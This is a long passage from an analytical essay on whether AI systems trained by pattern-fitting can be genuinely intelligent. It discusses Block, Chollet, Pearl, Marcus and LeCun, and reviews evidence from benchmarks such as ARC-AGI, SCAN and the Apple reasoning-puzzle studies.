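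The machine would pass a one-hour Turing test, but Block wrote that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun in advance. Block compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games look brilliant, but they aren't evidence that he can play.

Such a machine could not exist in practice. Block roughly estimated that an hour allows 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, assuming 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and 100 sentences per conversation. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block replied that he was attacking a definition of intelligence, which a single conceivable counterexample is enough to refute.

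Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist, answered him in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) and in a longer paper, *There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines*. He argues that physical limits prevent a machine from passing a reasonably long test from memory alone, so a long conversation is still good evidence about the intelligence of any machine that someone could actually build. The same reasoning applies to language models. GPT-3's weights fit into a few hundred gigabytes, which is far too little space to store a reply to every conversation. It may still have memorised particular passages, so a good answer to a familiar question is much weaker evidence than a good answer to a new one.

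Legg and Hutter gave both philosophers the same response. They don't care whether a machine uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table, as long as it succeeds across a vast range of environments. Understanding makes a practical difference only if it improves performance in some environment, and their measure already includes any such improvement.

Block accepted that intelligence could come from processes unlike human ones. He imagined Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films but whose psychology works quite differently, and he thought it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He held only that some processes rule intelligence out. His machine lacks the necessary "richness" of information processing, but he admitted he could not say much about what that richness is.

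### How efficiently a system learns

Chollet objects to judging a system by skill alone because engineers can produce skill without intelligence. They can build in knowledge of the task, which he calls priors, or provide so much experience that any new case closely resembles an old one. Given enough examples, a program that repeats the stored response to the most similar example could master any video game.

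His definition therefore measures how efficiently a system turns priors and experience into new skills. If two systems have similar priors and get the same amount of practice on tasks not revealed in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses this as the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that the learning required.

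Tasks also differ in how far the test is from the practice. Chollet defines this generalisation difficulty as:

difficulty = H(S given T) / H(S)

S is the shortest program that does well enough on the test, and H(S) is its length. T is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples. H(S given T) is the length of the shortest program that produces S from T. A value near 0 means that T also works on the test. A value near 1 means that T is almost no help in producing S.

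Suppose the task is to write words backwards, and all the training words have three letters. Swapping the first and last letters always works on these words, turning "cat" into "tac". If the test words also have three letters, the difficulty is close to 0. The rule fails on longer words, which require a solution that the training examples did not force the system to find. If the full solution took 200 bits and 150 of them were still missing, the difficulty would be 0.75. The swapping rule is a shortcut, like the hospital marker in the pneumonia study.

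Chollet also separates the learner from what it produces. In his terms, a network that has finished training on one game is a "skill program", and the training system that created it is the candidate for intelligence. This excludes an image classifier with fixed weights. A language model is harder to classify, because it can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same.

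In 2019, Chollet thought that deep learning systems generalised only to cases close to their training data, but that later methods derived from deep learning might do better. He designed a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, to test this, and scores have since risen sharply.

Chollet deliberately uses a human scale for intelligence. People are good at finding a short route through a few points, but they are worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one. He concludes that human intelligence is itself specialised and that it makes no sense to measure every system on one universal scale, as Legg and Hutter try to do.

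*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all the word means. A retired judge who is slow to learn new software, for example, may still reason very well about law. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful for research, not that it is the one true definition.

### Five hard cases

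Applying the three approaches to the same cases shows where they disagree.

| Case | Behaviour | Inner process | Efficient learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless dictation program | No, one narrow skill | Searle: no; Block: depends how it works | No, it has stopped learning |
| Pocket calculator | No | No | No |
| Block's lookup table | Yes, if conversation is enough | No | No |
| Person who recognises faces but can't say how | Yes | Yes | Yes |
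| System that solves new puzzles but sees poorly | Yes, if few of the tasks need sight | Searle: no; Block: possibly | Yes, at least for puzzles |

A dictation program fails a behavioural test of intelligence only because it can do nothing but transcribe speech. A system built with the same methods that could do many things would not fail for that reason. On Chollet's view, the fair thing to judge is the training procedure, which needs a great deal of experience. Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of audio, which a person listening to speech for ten hours a day would need about 186 years to hear.

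A calculator works out answers that its designers never stored in a table, yet nobody calls it intelligent. Calculating an answer instead of retrieving it is therefore not enough for intelligence, and a critic of Block's lookup table still has to say what would be enough.

Block's table divides the approaches most clearly, but it also exposes a difficulty for Chollet's. If a judge explained a newly invented word game to the table, it would play sensibly, because the programmers had included that conversation too. This would look like very fast learning from the outside, and we can deny that it is learning only because we know how the programmers made the table. Chollet's measure likewise depends on facts about a system's priors and training, which the makers of today's large models often do not publish.

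Most people can recognise a friend's face without being able to say which features they relied on. If matching patterns without stating reasons disqualified a system from being intelligent, this human ability would not count as intelligence either. A sceptic might consistently reply that people are intelligent for other reasons and that recognising faces is no part of it. But premise (2) would then claim only that recognition is not the whole of intelligence, which hardly anyone denies.

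Kimi K3 resembles the puzzle-solver with poor sight, since it did far better at competition mathematics than at BabyVision's simple visual questions. Legg and Hutter recount that David Wechsler added non-verbal problems to intelligence tests because the older tests put deaf people at an unfair disadvantage. By the same reasoning, a system's failure to see a puzzle properly is weak evidence that it can't solve it. But if a system is supposed to act in a visible world, poor sight limits what it can learn and do, and a broad measure of intelligence should include that.

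### Chess and the moving standard

Defenders of AI often reply that critics change the definition whenever a machine meets it. The historian Pamela McCorduck wrote that each time someone got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics said "that's not thinking". The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in 2002 that once people understand how a system works, they dismiss it as just computation. This pattern is known as the AI effect. Speech recognition followed the same pattern, going from a central problem of AI research to an ordinary feature of phones.

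Chollet thinks the critics were often right. No one is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using abilities that work on many other things. In 1973 the AI pioneer Allen Newell expected a chess program to need much of the same planning, memory and learning. Deep Blue won its 1997 match mostly by searching enormous numbers of moves, and neither the program nor the knowledge gained in building it was much use beyond similar board games. Legg and Hutter point out that Garry Kasparov would still have been a formidable player if the rules had changed, while Deep Blue would have needed its engineers to reprogram it.

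Chess can become poor evidence of intelligence even if the definition of intelligence does not change. Suppose that 90% of systems with general ability can play master-level chess, and only 1% of systems without it can. Seeing a system play at that level then multiplies the odds that it has general ability by 90/1, or 90. If engineers discover a narrow method that lets 80% of systems without general ability play that well, the same observation multiplies the odds by only 90/80, or about 1.1.

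This defence works only if someone has shown that a narrow method succeeds, as Deep Blue's engineers did for chess. Saying that a system must have used some narrow trick because it is a machine assumes the conclusion. The reaction Brooks described is even weaker. If neuroscientists one day explained in full how people think, nobody would conclude that people don't think.

### Moravec's paradox

People say that a system "merely recognises images" because seeing feels easy. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers comparatively easily, but that giving them the perception and movement of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. This is now called Moravec's paradox, though others also noticed it in the 1980s.

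Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to improve sight and movement, but perhaps less than a hundred thousand to improve abstract thought. People underestimate how hard the older skills are because they use them without conscious effort, while abstract thought feels hard because people are not very good at it. Early AI researchers made this mistake. After writing programs that proved theorems and solved algebra problems, many of them expected vision and common sense to follow soon. Brooks later remarked that they had defined intelligence as whatever highly educated male scientists found challenging.

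The paradox is less reliable as a forecast. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that it describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on, not which will be hard. Tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, attract little attention, so the remaining examples make the pattern look stronger than it is. Deep learning also solved image labelling in the 2010s, well before any program could write a competent essay.

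Difficulty doesn't prove intelligence either. Digestion is ancient, complex and hard to engineer, but nobody thinks it is a form of thought. But the paradox does undermine the assumption that a task is simple because it feels effortless. Adults need no special training for BabyVision's puzzles, yet the leading models of early 2026 did badly on them. Perception's apparent simplicity is therefore not a good enough reason to exclude it from genuine intelligence.

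### What premise (2) needs

To defend premise (2) as a claim about the world, a critic has to name a property that intelligent beings have and explain why fitting patterns cannot produce it. Defining "genuine" intelligence as whatever pattern-fitting systems lack makes the premise true only by definition. Marcus's concession about deep networks implies that the word "pattern" is not a reason by itself.

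Dessalles does name a property when he requires AI to reproduce human cognitive mechanisms. But this would exclude Block's Martians, however well they wrote and reasoned. Unless Dessalles can explain why no other mechanism would suffice, his requirement defines human intelligence and leaves open whether other kinds are possible.

Searle takes genuine intelligence to require understanding, and he argues, rather than just stipulates, that programs alone can't produce it. But his argument gives little support to the rest of the sceptical case, since a program without understanding in his sense could still prove theorems or do most office work.

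Pearl's version is easier to test because he names a specific ability, working out what would happen if someone intervened in the world. A version based on Chollet's work is also easier to test. It claims that systems trained by fitting patterns cannot efficiently learn tasks very different from their training examples, and it doesn't need the word "genuine". Researchers can publish in advance which result would refute this claim, then give people and machines the same unfamiliar tasks and count how much practice each needs. The claim might turn out to be true of image classifiers and false of reasoning models.

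## Whether the limits of recognisers carry over to systems built the same way

The sceptical argument goes from premise (3), that engineers build today's general systems by the same methods as recognisers, to (4), that these systems also lack genuine intelligence. This step works only if the recognisers' limits come from the method. A potter makes both cups and roof tiles by firing clay. Both break easily because fired clay is brittle, but a roof tile can't hold tea because of its shape, so that limit doesn't carry over to cups.

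### What "the same methods" covers

The table compares the 2012 ImageNet network with a typical reasoning model of 2026. Companies publish few details of their leading models, so the third column describes reasoning models in general.

| | Image classifier, 2012 | Reasoning model, 2026 | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training procedure | Back-propagation and gradient descent | Back-propagation and gradient descent | Yes |
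| Architecture | Eight layers of weights, five of them convolutional | Usually a transformer with many more layers | Partly |
| Training task | Choose one of 1,000 labels | Predict the next token, then complete tasks | No |
| Data | 1.2 million labelled photographs | Tens of trillions of tokens, often with images | No |
| Reinforcement | None | Many scored attempts at tasks | No |
| Steps before answering | One pass through the layers | Often thousands of written tokens | No |
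| Tools | None | Web search, running programs, editing files | No |

Premise (3) is true of the first row and partly true of the second. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. Its main component, attention, calculates how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion. After "The bareheaded man needed a", the network can draw heavily on "bareheaded" although it is several words back. Unlike a convolutional layer, which combines neighbouring pixels in the same way in every picture, attention combines tokens differently in every sentence.

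Writing out steps also changes what a network can compute. In one pass, it performs a fixed number of operations however hard the question is. A reasoning model uses the text it has already written as input, so later calculations can build on earlier results.

### One procedure, two solutions

Even the shared row does not settle what a system learns, because very different internal methods can produce the same low error.

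In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan, Lieberum and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 = 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got those right but did badly on the rest, as a memorised table would. After thousands more passes over the same sums, with a penalty on large weights, it got nearly all the others right too. They examined the weights and found that the network now converted numbers into angles and combined them with trigonometric identities.

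The same network, procedure and data had produced first something like Block's lookup table and then a general method of adding. So we can't tell whether a system has a general method just from knowing that it was trained by gradient descent. This result doesn't show that language models find general methods, because real tasks rarely offer 30% of all possible cases as training examples. But the critics still need a more specific reason than the training method, and several offer one.

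### Pearl's ladder

Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect onto three rungs, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, label seeing, doing and imagining. In the notation of *3 layer causal hierarchy*, slightly simplified, they are:

association: P(y | x), the probability of y in cases where we observe x

intervention: P(y | do(x)), the probability of y if we set x ourselves

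counterfactual: P(y under x | x′, y′), the probability that y would have happened under x, given that x′ and y′ actually happened

Each rung of the causal hierarchy requires more detailed information than the one below (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008, *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*). Suppose a school has exam records for 1,000 pupils. Of the 500 who had a tutor, 390 (78%) passed, compared with 210 (42%) of the 500 who didn't. At least two situations could have produced these records.

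In the first, tutoring has no effect. Half the pupils are keen, and 80% of keen pupils hire a tutor, compared with 20% of the others. Keen pupils pass 90% of the time and the others 30%, with or without a tutor. The pass rate among tutored pupils is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 78%. If the school gave tutors to all pupils or to none, the pass rate would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 60%.

In the second case, the school assigns tutors by lottery and tutoring works, so giving everyone a tutor would raise the pass rate to 78%. In the first case, the pass rate would be 60%. The association is the same in both cases, so more records of the same two facts would not help tell them apart.

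Ana had a tutor in the second situation and passed. Even a perfect experiment can't settle whether she would have passed without one. It shows that 78% of pupils would pass with a tutor and 42% without. At least 20% would pass either way, since 78 + 42 is 20 more than 100, and at most 42% would. So the chance that a pupil like Ana would have passed anyway is between 20/78 (26%) and 42/78 (54%). Narrowing that range requires some knowledge of how tutoring works.

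*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves that, without assumptions about how the data arose, substantive causal conclusions are possible only in a "meager" (mathematically, negligibly small) set of causal models. Pearl (2018) lists seven tasks that he considers beyond any system that learns only associations.

This description fits image classifiers well, because nobody intervenes on anything in their training data, but it fits language models less well. The text they are trained on includes reports of clinical trials, repair manuals and arguments about what would have happened if someone had acted differently, so it contains statements from all three rungs. During reinforcement learning, a model can also intervene on a program by changing a line, running the program and receiving the result.

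Lampinen, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) tested part of this reply in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They trained a network only to imitate an expert who experimented on a set of variables and then used the results. The network went on to choose useful experiments and act on their results in problems with causal links that were absent from its training. So passive training can produce a strategy for finding causes, at least in a small artificial setting.

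Sceptics can answer that a model might just repeat causal statements, as Zečević, Willig, Dhami and colleagues argued in *Causal Parrots* (2023). A model that states that altitude lowers temperature may have been trained on that exact sentence. Ibeling and Icard's theorem doesn't settle which view is right, because it is about what can be inferred from the data, and a system may fail to infer what its data allow.

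### Darwiche's functions and models

Adnan Darwiche, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, drew a related distinction in 2018 between model-based and function-based programs. To find a dog in a hat in a photograph, a model-based program would represent facts about dogs and hats and reason with them. A function-based program has a formula that turns pixels into labels. Engineers fit the formula to examples, and the program then only has to evaluate it.

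Darwiche accepted that a function can describe any behaviour, intelligent or not. But the right action may depend on everything that has happened to someone, and he thought a function covering every possible life history might be too large to write down compactly or to estimate from any available data. He took the success of deep learning as evidence that recognising speech and objects needs only fairly simple functions. He pointed out that many animals, such as eagles, also have these abilities but don't build things like telescopes.

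His own discussion of AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, suggests a reply. AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a search through possible moves, so its makers did not have to fit one enormous function from positions to moves. A reasoning model has a similar advantage because it can apply one learned function many times.

Suppose someone hides a coin under one of five cups and swaps pairs of cups a hundred times. A network that answers in one pass must work out the combined effect of all the swaps with a fixed number of layers. If it writes down the coin's position after each swap, every step is easy. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that written steps enlarge the class of problems a transformer can solve, given a widely held assumption in the theory of computation. The proof shows that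 suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

Darwiche wanted researchers to combine functions with models, not to abandon neural networks. A language model that writes a simulation, runs it and uses the output is such a combination. His argument therefore applies much more strongly to a network that answers in one pass than to a 2026 system with tools.

### Recombining known parts

In 2018, Marcus listed ten problems with deep learning, several of which concern combining familiar parts in new ways. In one of his examples, a reader who is told that a "schmister" is a sister over 10 but under 21 can say whether they have any. He wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning from a verbal definition like this and worked best with thousands or millions of examples.

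He blamed the way networks represent things. In his view, they learn correlations between features in a flat list, while a sentence has parts inside parts. In "the teenager who previously crossed the Atlantic set a record", a reader has to connect "set a record" to the teenager, not the Atlantic. In his Nautilus essay, he adds that people use variables, as in the equation x = y + 2. Someone who understands the equation can put in any number for y, even one they have never used before.

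Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni built a test of this ability, SCAN, in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). It has about 20,000 simple commands that a network must translate into actions. For example, "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. When the test commands were a random sample, the best network got 99.8% right. The researchers then trained networks on "jump" by itself and on every kind of command with other verbs, and tested them on commands such as "jump twice". The best score was 1.2%. Networks trained only on short action sequences did badly on longer ones, with a best score of 21%.

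Anyone who understands "jump" and "walk twice" can understand "jump twice". In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni trained a transformer to develop this ability through a long series of small puzzles, each with its own vocabulary. If "dax" means a red circle, "wif" means a green one and "dax fep" means three red ones, then "wif fep" should mean three green ones. Memorising the meanings didn't help because they kept changing. On new puzzles the network was right about 82% of the time and people about 81%. A version trained in the same way for SCAN made errors on fewer than 1% of the "jump" tests, but it still got all the longer sequences wrong.

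A model's success on long commands also depends on how it works through them. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli, Hou and colleagues, 2022) gave an OpenAI model 14 examples of how to divide a long command into shorter ones and translate them in order. The model then got 99.7% of the long SCAN commands right. This rules out the idea that no network trained by gradient descent can do the task. It does not show that the model would have found the solution alone, because the researchers supplied the method of division and the commands had been on the internet for years.

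Transformers also have a mechanism that does part of what Marcus wanted from variables. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) describes attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. If a text contains "Zorvic Plamt" and later "Zorvic", such a component makes "Plamt" more probable. This works for made-up names, so the component must be applying a rule about positions in the text rather than recalling a memorised pair of words.

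Critics of neural networks have previously mistaken the limits of one design for limits of the method. In the 1980s, a well-known network that produced the past tense of English verbs represented each word as a set of overlapping three-sound pieces called Wickelphones. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) suggests that the linguists Steven Pinker and Alan Prince, among others, mistook the problems with Wickelphones for a fundamental limitation of the neural network approach to language. Modern language models don't use Wickelphones. Marcus, who was Pinker's student, was right about the networks of 2018, but the cause he proposed does not apply equally to every network built since.

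### A child's eyes and a model's text

LeCun defines a world model as something that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and a possible action. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's 2024 *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he says that a system could probably learn one by prediction, but most probably not by predicting words, because language carries too little information.

He supported this with a calculation. A large language model was trained on 10¹³ tokens of about 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. At 20 megabytes per second, the child's eyes have supplied about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes, nearly sixty times as much as the model's training data.

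The gap has since closed in his own estimates. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that in 2026 he put both the internet's text and the child's visual input at roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. His figure for text had grown fivefold, and his new figure for the child works out to only about 1.7 megabytes per second.

Measurements of the eye support the lower rate. Koch, McLean and colleagues recorded from guinea pig retinas and estimated that about 100,000 output cells together send 875,000 bits per second (*How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, 2006). A human retina has about ten times as many of these cells, which gives roughly 1.1 megabytes per second. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts the capacity of the optic nerve at 100 megabits per second or less, but estimates that people take in and act on only about 10 bits per second.

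| Estimate of visual input | Bytes per second | Bytes by age four | Relative to 10¹⁴ bytes of text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LeCun, 2024 | 20 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 12 times |
| Zheng and Meister, upper limit for one optic nerve | 12.5 million | 7.2 × 10¹⁴ | 7 times |
| LeCun, 2026 | 1.7 million | 10¹⁴ | Equal |
| Koch and colleagues, scaled to one human eye | 1.1 million | 6.3 × 10¹³ | 0.6 times |
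| Zheng and Meister, information people use | 1.25 | 7.2 × 10⁷ | Less than a millionth |

The last row compares filtered vision with unfiltered text, which biases the comparison against vision. English carries about 1 bit per character, so 10¹⁴ characters hold about 1.25 × 10¹³ bytes of information, still about 170,000 times the child's total. The answer depends almost entirely on whether we count what reaches the brain or what a person can report and use. Zheng and Meister doubt that unconscious learning closes much of the gap, though they can't rule it out.

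Lex Fridman raised the compression objection in the interview. LeCun replied that the environment is much richer than anything language can express, and that people plan physical actions with mental models that have little to do with words. This seems a better argument than the byte count because it concerns the kind of information rather than the quantity.

Blind children are a difficulty for the stronger versions of his view. They receive none of the visual data in the calculation, yet *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) notes that they learn language largely without problems. They can still touch, hear and act, so they don't show that text alone is enough. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* prints a comment that makes the same objection about blind children and adds that the comparison should also count the images today's models train on.

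Training networks on video closer to what children see doesn't automatically make them learn like children either. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026) tested networks that learn words by matching speech to what a child's head-mounted camera records. Word learning improved much faster with more data when the visual part of the network had been trained on internet images rather than children's video. Children evidently get something from their experience that these networks do not.

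Inefficient learning is one weakness that language models clearly share with image classifiers. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) examines two small language models trained on about 230 billion words, roughly 2,300 times the 100 million or so that a child hears by the age of 13. The larger model picked the grammatical sentence from a pair 80.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The comparison with children is rough, because children hear speech that responds to them and models get adult writing.

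### Evidence of a board inside a network

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins, Bau and colleagues (2022) tested directly whether next-token prediction can produce a world model. They used Othello, a game in which players place discs on a 64-square board and turn over the discs they trap. They trained a transformer to predict the next move from lists of moves such as "C4, C3, D3". The training data never included a board or the rules.

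The network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To check for memorisation, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any of the games that started with it. Its error rate on those games was 0.02%.

They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell from the network's internal numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. The best were wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for probes on an untrained network. A probe may find information that the network never uses, so they also changed the internal numbers until the probe's output showed that one disc had switched colour. The network's predictions changed to match the legal moves on the altered board. They averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the predictions had stayed the same.

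This is good evidence that a network trained only to predict the next item can form an internal model and use it. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports that other researchers have since found similar representations for chess, checkers and mazes.

Othello has a few exact rules, and the training set contained about 20 million games. Results from other settings are less favourable. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen, Rambachan and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes in Manhattan. The routes that one network produced were almost always valid, but the street map they implied included impossible streets. When the researchers forced an unexpected turn at about 1% of junctions, only about two-thirds of that network's routes still reached the destination. A network trained on random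 routes instead of shortest ones handled these detours far better, so the weakness came at least partly from the training data.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang, Rambachan and colleagues (2025) examined what such networks learn instead. One network predicted the orbits of planets accurately, but when the researchers trained it further to predict the force on a planet, its answers implied a law that did not resemble Newton's. Networks trained on Othello tended to treat two boards as alike if they allowed the same next moves, even when the discs were in different places. Grouping boards this way is enough to predict the next move, and it helps explain how a network can represent part of the board without a full model of the game.

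Experiments on language models have had similarly mixed results. LeCun said in 2024 that language models "spit out one token after the other without planning the answer". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports a counterexample in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. As the model started the second line of a rhyming couplet, it already had an internal representation of "rabbit", the word that would end the line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit".

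But information inside a model can fade. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) used stories in which a character acts inconsistently with earlier facts. At the end of the sentence describing that action, a simple probe detected the inconsistency with about 80% accuracy. By the end of the story, its accuracy had usually fallen sharply, especially for smaller models.

Small errors also add up when a model predicts several steps ahead. *World Models* (2026), a survey, reports that language models become substantially less accurate as they simulate longer sequences of events. If each step were right 95% of the time and errors were independent, a twenty-step prediction would be entirely right only 36% of the time. A tool can remove this problem for some tasks, since a correct program doesn't accumulate errors from step to step.

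The language model still has to write the right program. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tested five current language models on writing runnable world models of games and everyday situations. Of the 134 valid game models, only 28 exactly matched the reference version's structure. The language models mostly added structure that the reference did not have. The paper suggests that a game probably has several reasonable descriptions if all five language models differed from the reference on it, so a mismatch is not always an error.

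### The form of premise (4) that survives

As a deduction from the training method, (4) fails. The clock-arithmetic and Othello networks came from back-propagation and gradient descent, and both learned more than surface associations. A weaker version does have support:

A general system trained by these methods may answer familiar questions correctly even though it has only a partial model of the situation, and so may fail when the situation changes.

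This is the general form of shortcut learning, and nothing in the last five rows of the first table prevents it. Reinforcement rewards attempts that pass a check, so a partial model that passes can survive this training too, though varied tasks make that harder. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel, Bellot and colleagues prove that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The theorem does not establish whether a particular language model is such an agent.

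Unlike (4), 4a doesn't let us infer in advance which abilities a system lacks. A critic who thinks a reasoning model only partly understands a subject has to test that model in a changed situation, as Vafa and colleagues did with their taxi routes. Image classifiers' failures on such tests in 2018 are a reason to run the tests on newer systems, but they don't show how those systems will perform.

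## Whether current systems solve problems unlike those they were trained on

An unfamiliar problem can be a textbook exercise with one detail altered, a known puzzle at an unusual size, a game without instructions, or an unsolved question in mathematics. Researchers have tested general systems on all of these since 2024, and the results differ considerably by type.

### Familiar exercises with a detail changed

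*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh, Shahrokhi and colleagues at Apple, found that adding irrelevant remarks to school math exercises lowered language models' accuracy by up to 65 percentage points, and by 17.5 points for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88, or 190, because size doesn't affect the count, but several models subtracted the five smaller kiwis.

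Huang, Guo, Li and colleagues made deeper changes in *MATH-Perturb* (2025), which uses 279 competition problems. Suppose a problem asks how many ways six people can sit in a row. The answer is 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 720. The same method works for seven people, but it fails if the six sit at a round table and only their positions relative to each other matter, where the answer is 120. On problems changed so that the original method no longer worked, o1-mini's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points. Some of that drop is probably because the new versions are harder, but Huang and colleagues also found models applying the original method without checking whether it still fitted, a form of the shortcut behaviour seen in image classifiers.

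Newer models do better on tests like these, at least with pictures. They miscount the details of altered logos less often than 2025 models did, but they still get many wrong.

### Apple's growing puzzles

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The same method works for any number of discs, but each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. The shortest solution for N discs takes 2^N − 1 moves, so three discs take 7 moves, eight take 255 and fifteen take 32,767.

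In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models and ordinary language models on increasingly large versions of four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, and used a program to check every move. Ordinary models did at least as well as reasoning models on small puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and neither kind could solve the large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

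In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marcus took this as confirmation that even reasoning models do not reason reliably about cases unlike those in their training data.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which names Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. He objected that solving the largest towers takes more text than the models could produce. At about ten tokens per move, fifteen discs need some 330,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. He also pointed out that Apple had marked the models as failing some river-crossing puzzles that have no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people must cross under certain restrictions, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three. When Lawsen asked for a short program that solves the fifteen-disc tower instead of a list of moves, the models wrote one.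 He later called his paper a joke and admitted that it contained mistakes, but he was right about the impossible crossings.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal, Rocon and colleagues, 2025) then repeated two of the experiments. When given only solvable river crossings, the models handled more than 100 pairs. They still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, though the 255 moves required fit easily within the limit. Lawsen's objections therefore explain the river-crossing failures much better than the Hanoi ones.

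The Hanoi failures are harder to interpret than either side suggested. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time will complete 255 moves without error in 77% of attempts, 1,023 moves in 36%, and 32,767 moves almost never. Its success rate can therefore fall steeply even if it has the right method and only occasionally makes a mistake in carrying it out. This would also explain why supplying the method didn't help. It does not explain why the models cut their reasoning short, which looks more like abandoning the problem than making an occasional mistake.

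### Grids with a hidden rule

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles so that each one has a rule the solver has not practised, unlike the Tower of Hanoi, which appears in many textbooks. A puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and in each pair the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then gets a new starting grid and has at most two tries to produce the finished one with every square correct.

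Here is a made-up puzzle on a black five-by-five grid. The first example starts with a red block of three squares on the left and one blue square on the right, and only the red block remains in the finished grid. "Keep the red shape", "keep the shape on the left" and "keep the biggest shape" all explain this. The second example starts with two red squares on the left and a blue bar of four squares on the right, and only the blue bar remains, which rules out the first two explanations. The test grid has a red shape of three squares, a yellow one of two and a green one of five. The answer is the green shape alone, though neither example contains any green.

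A system can propose a rule, test it on the examples and revise it when the result is wrong. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the tests, calls this a refinement loop, and ARC Prize (2025) counted such loops among the main advances of that year.

GPT-4o, a standard language model without such reasoning, scored about 5% on the original puzzles in 2024. In December of that year, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76%, or 88% with far more computing. ARC Prize then released ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles combine several rules at once. At least two people had solved each puzzle, although the average tester solved only about 60% of them. In May 2025, o3 scored 3.0% on the new set. By mid-2026, the best commercial models scored above 90%.

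Competition entries took longer to reach high scores on ARC-AGI-2 because they run on limited hardware with no internet connection. The winner scored 24.03% in 2025. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams scored above 85% in the results of 4 December 2026. The highest score was 91.25%, from a system that Yi-Chia Chen built for Fields Model, an Austrian research initiative. Less than two years after the benchmark's release, the best scores were too high for it to separate systems well.

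### Games without instructions

ARC Prize (2026) describes ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, as a set of new environments resembling video games, which people find easy and even fun. The player sees a grid, tries a control and sees what changes, with no example pairs and no explanation of what the controls do or what counts as winning. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. In another, the player turns a hub and lengthens or shortens coloured mechanisms.

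The score depends on how many actions the player needs, because each action is a piece of experience and Chollet's definition of intelligence is about learning from little of it. Under the rule that ARC Prize published with the test:

score on a level = (human number of actions / system's number of actions)², up to a maximum of 1

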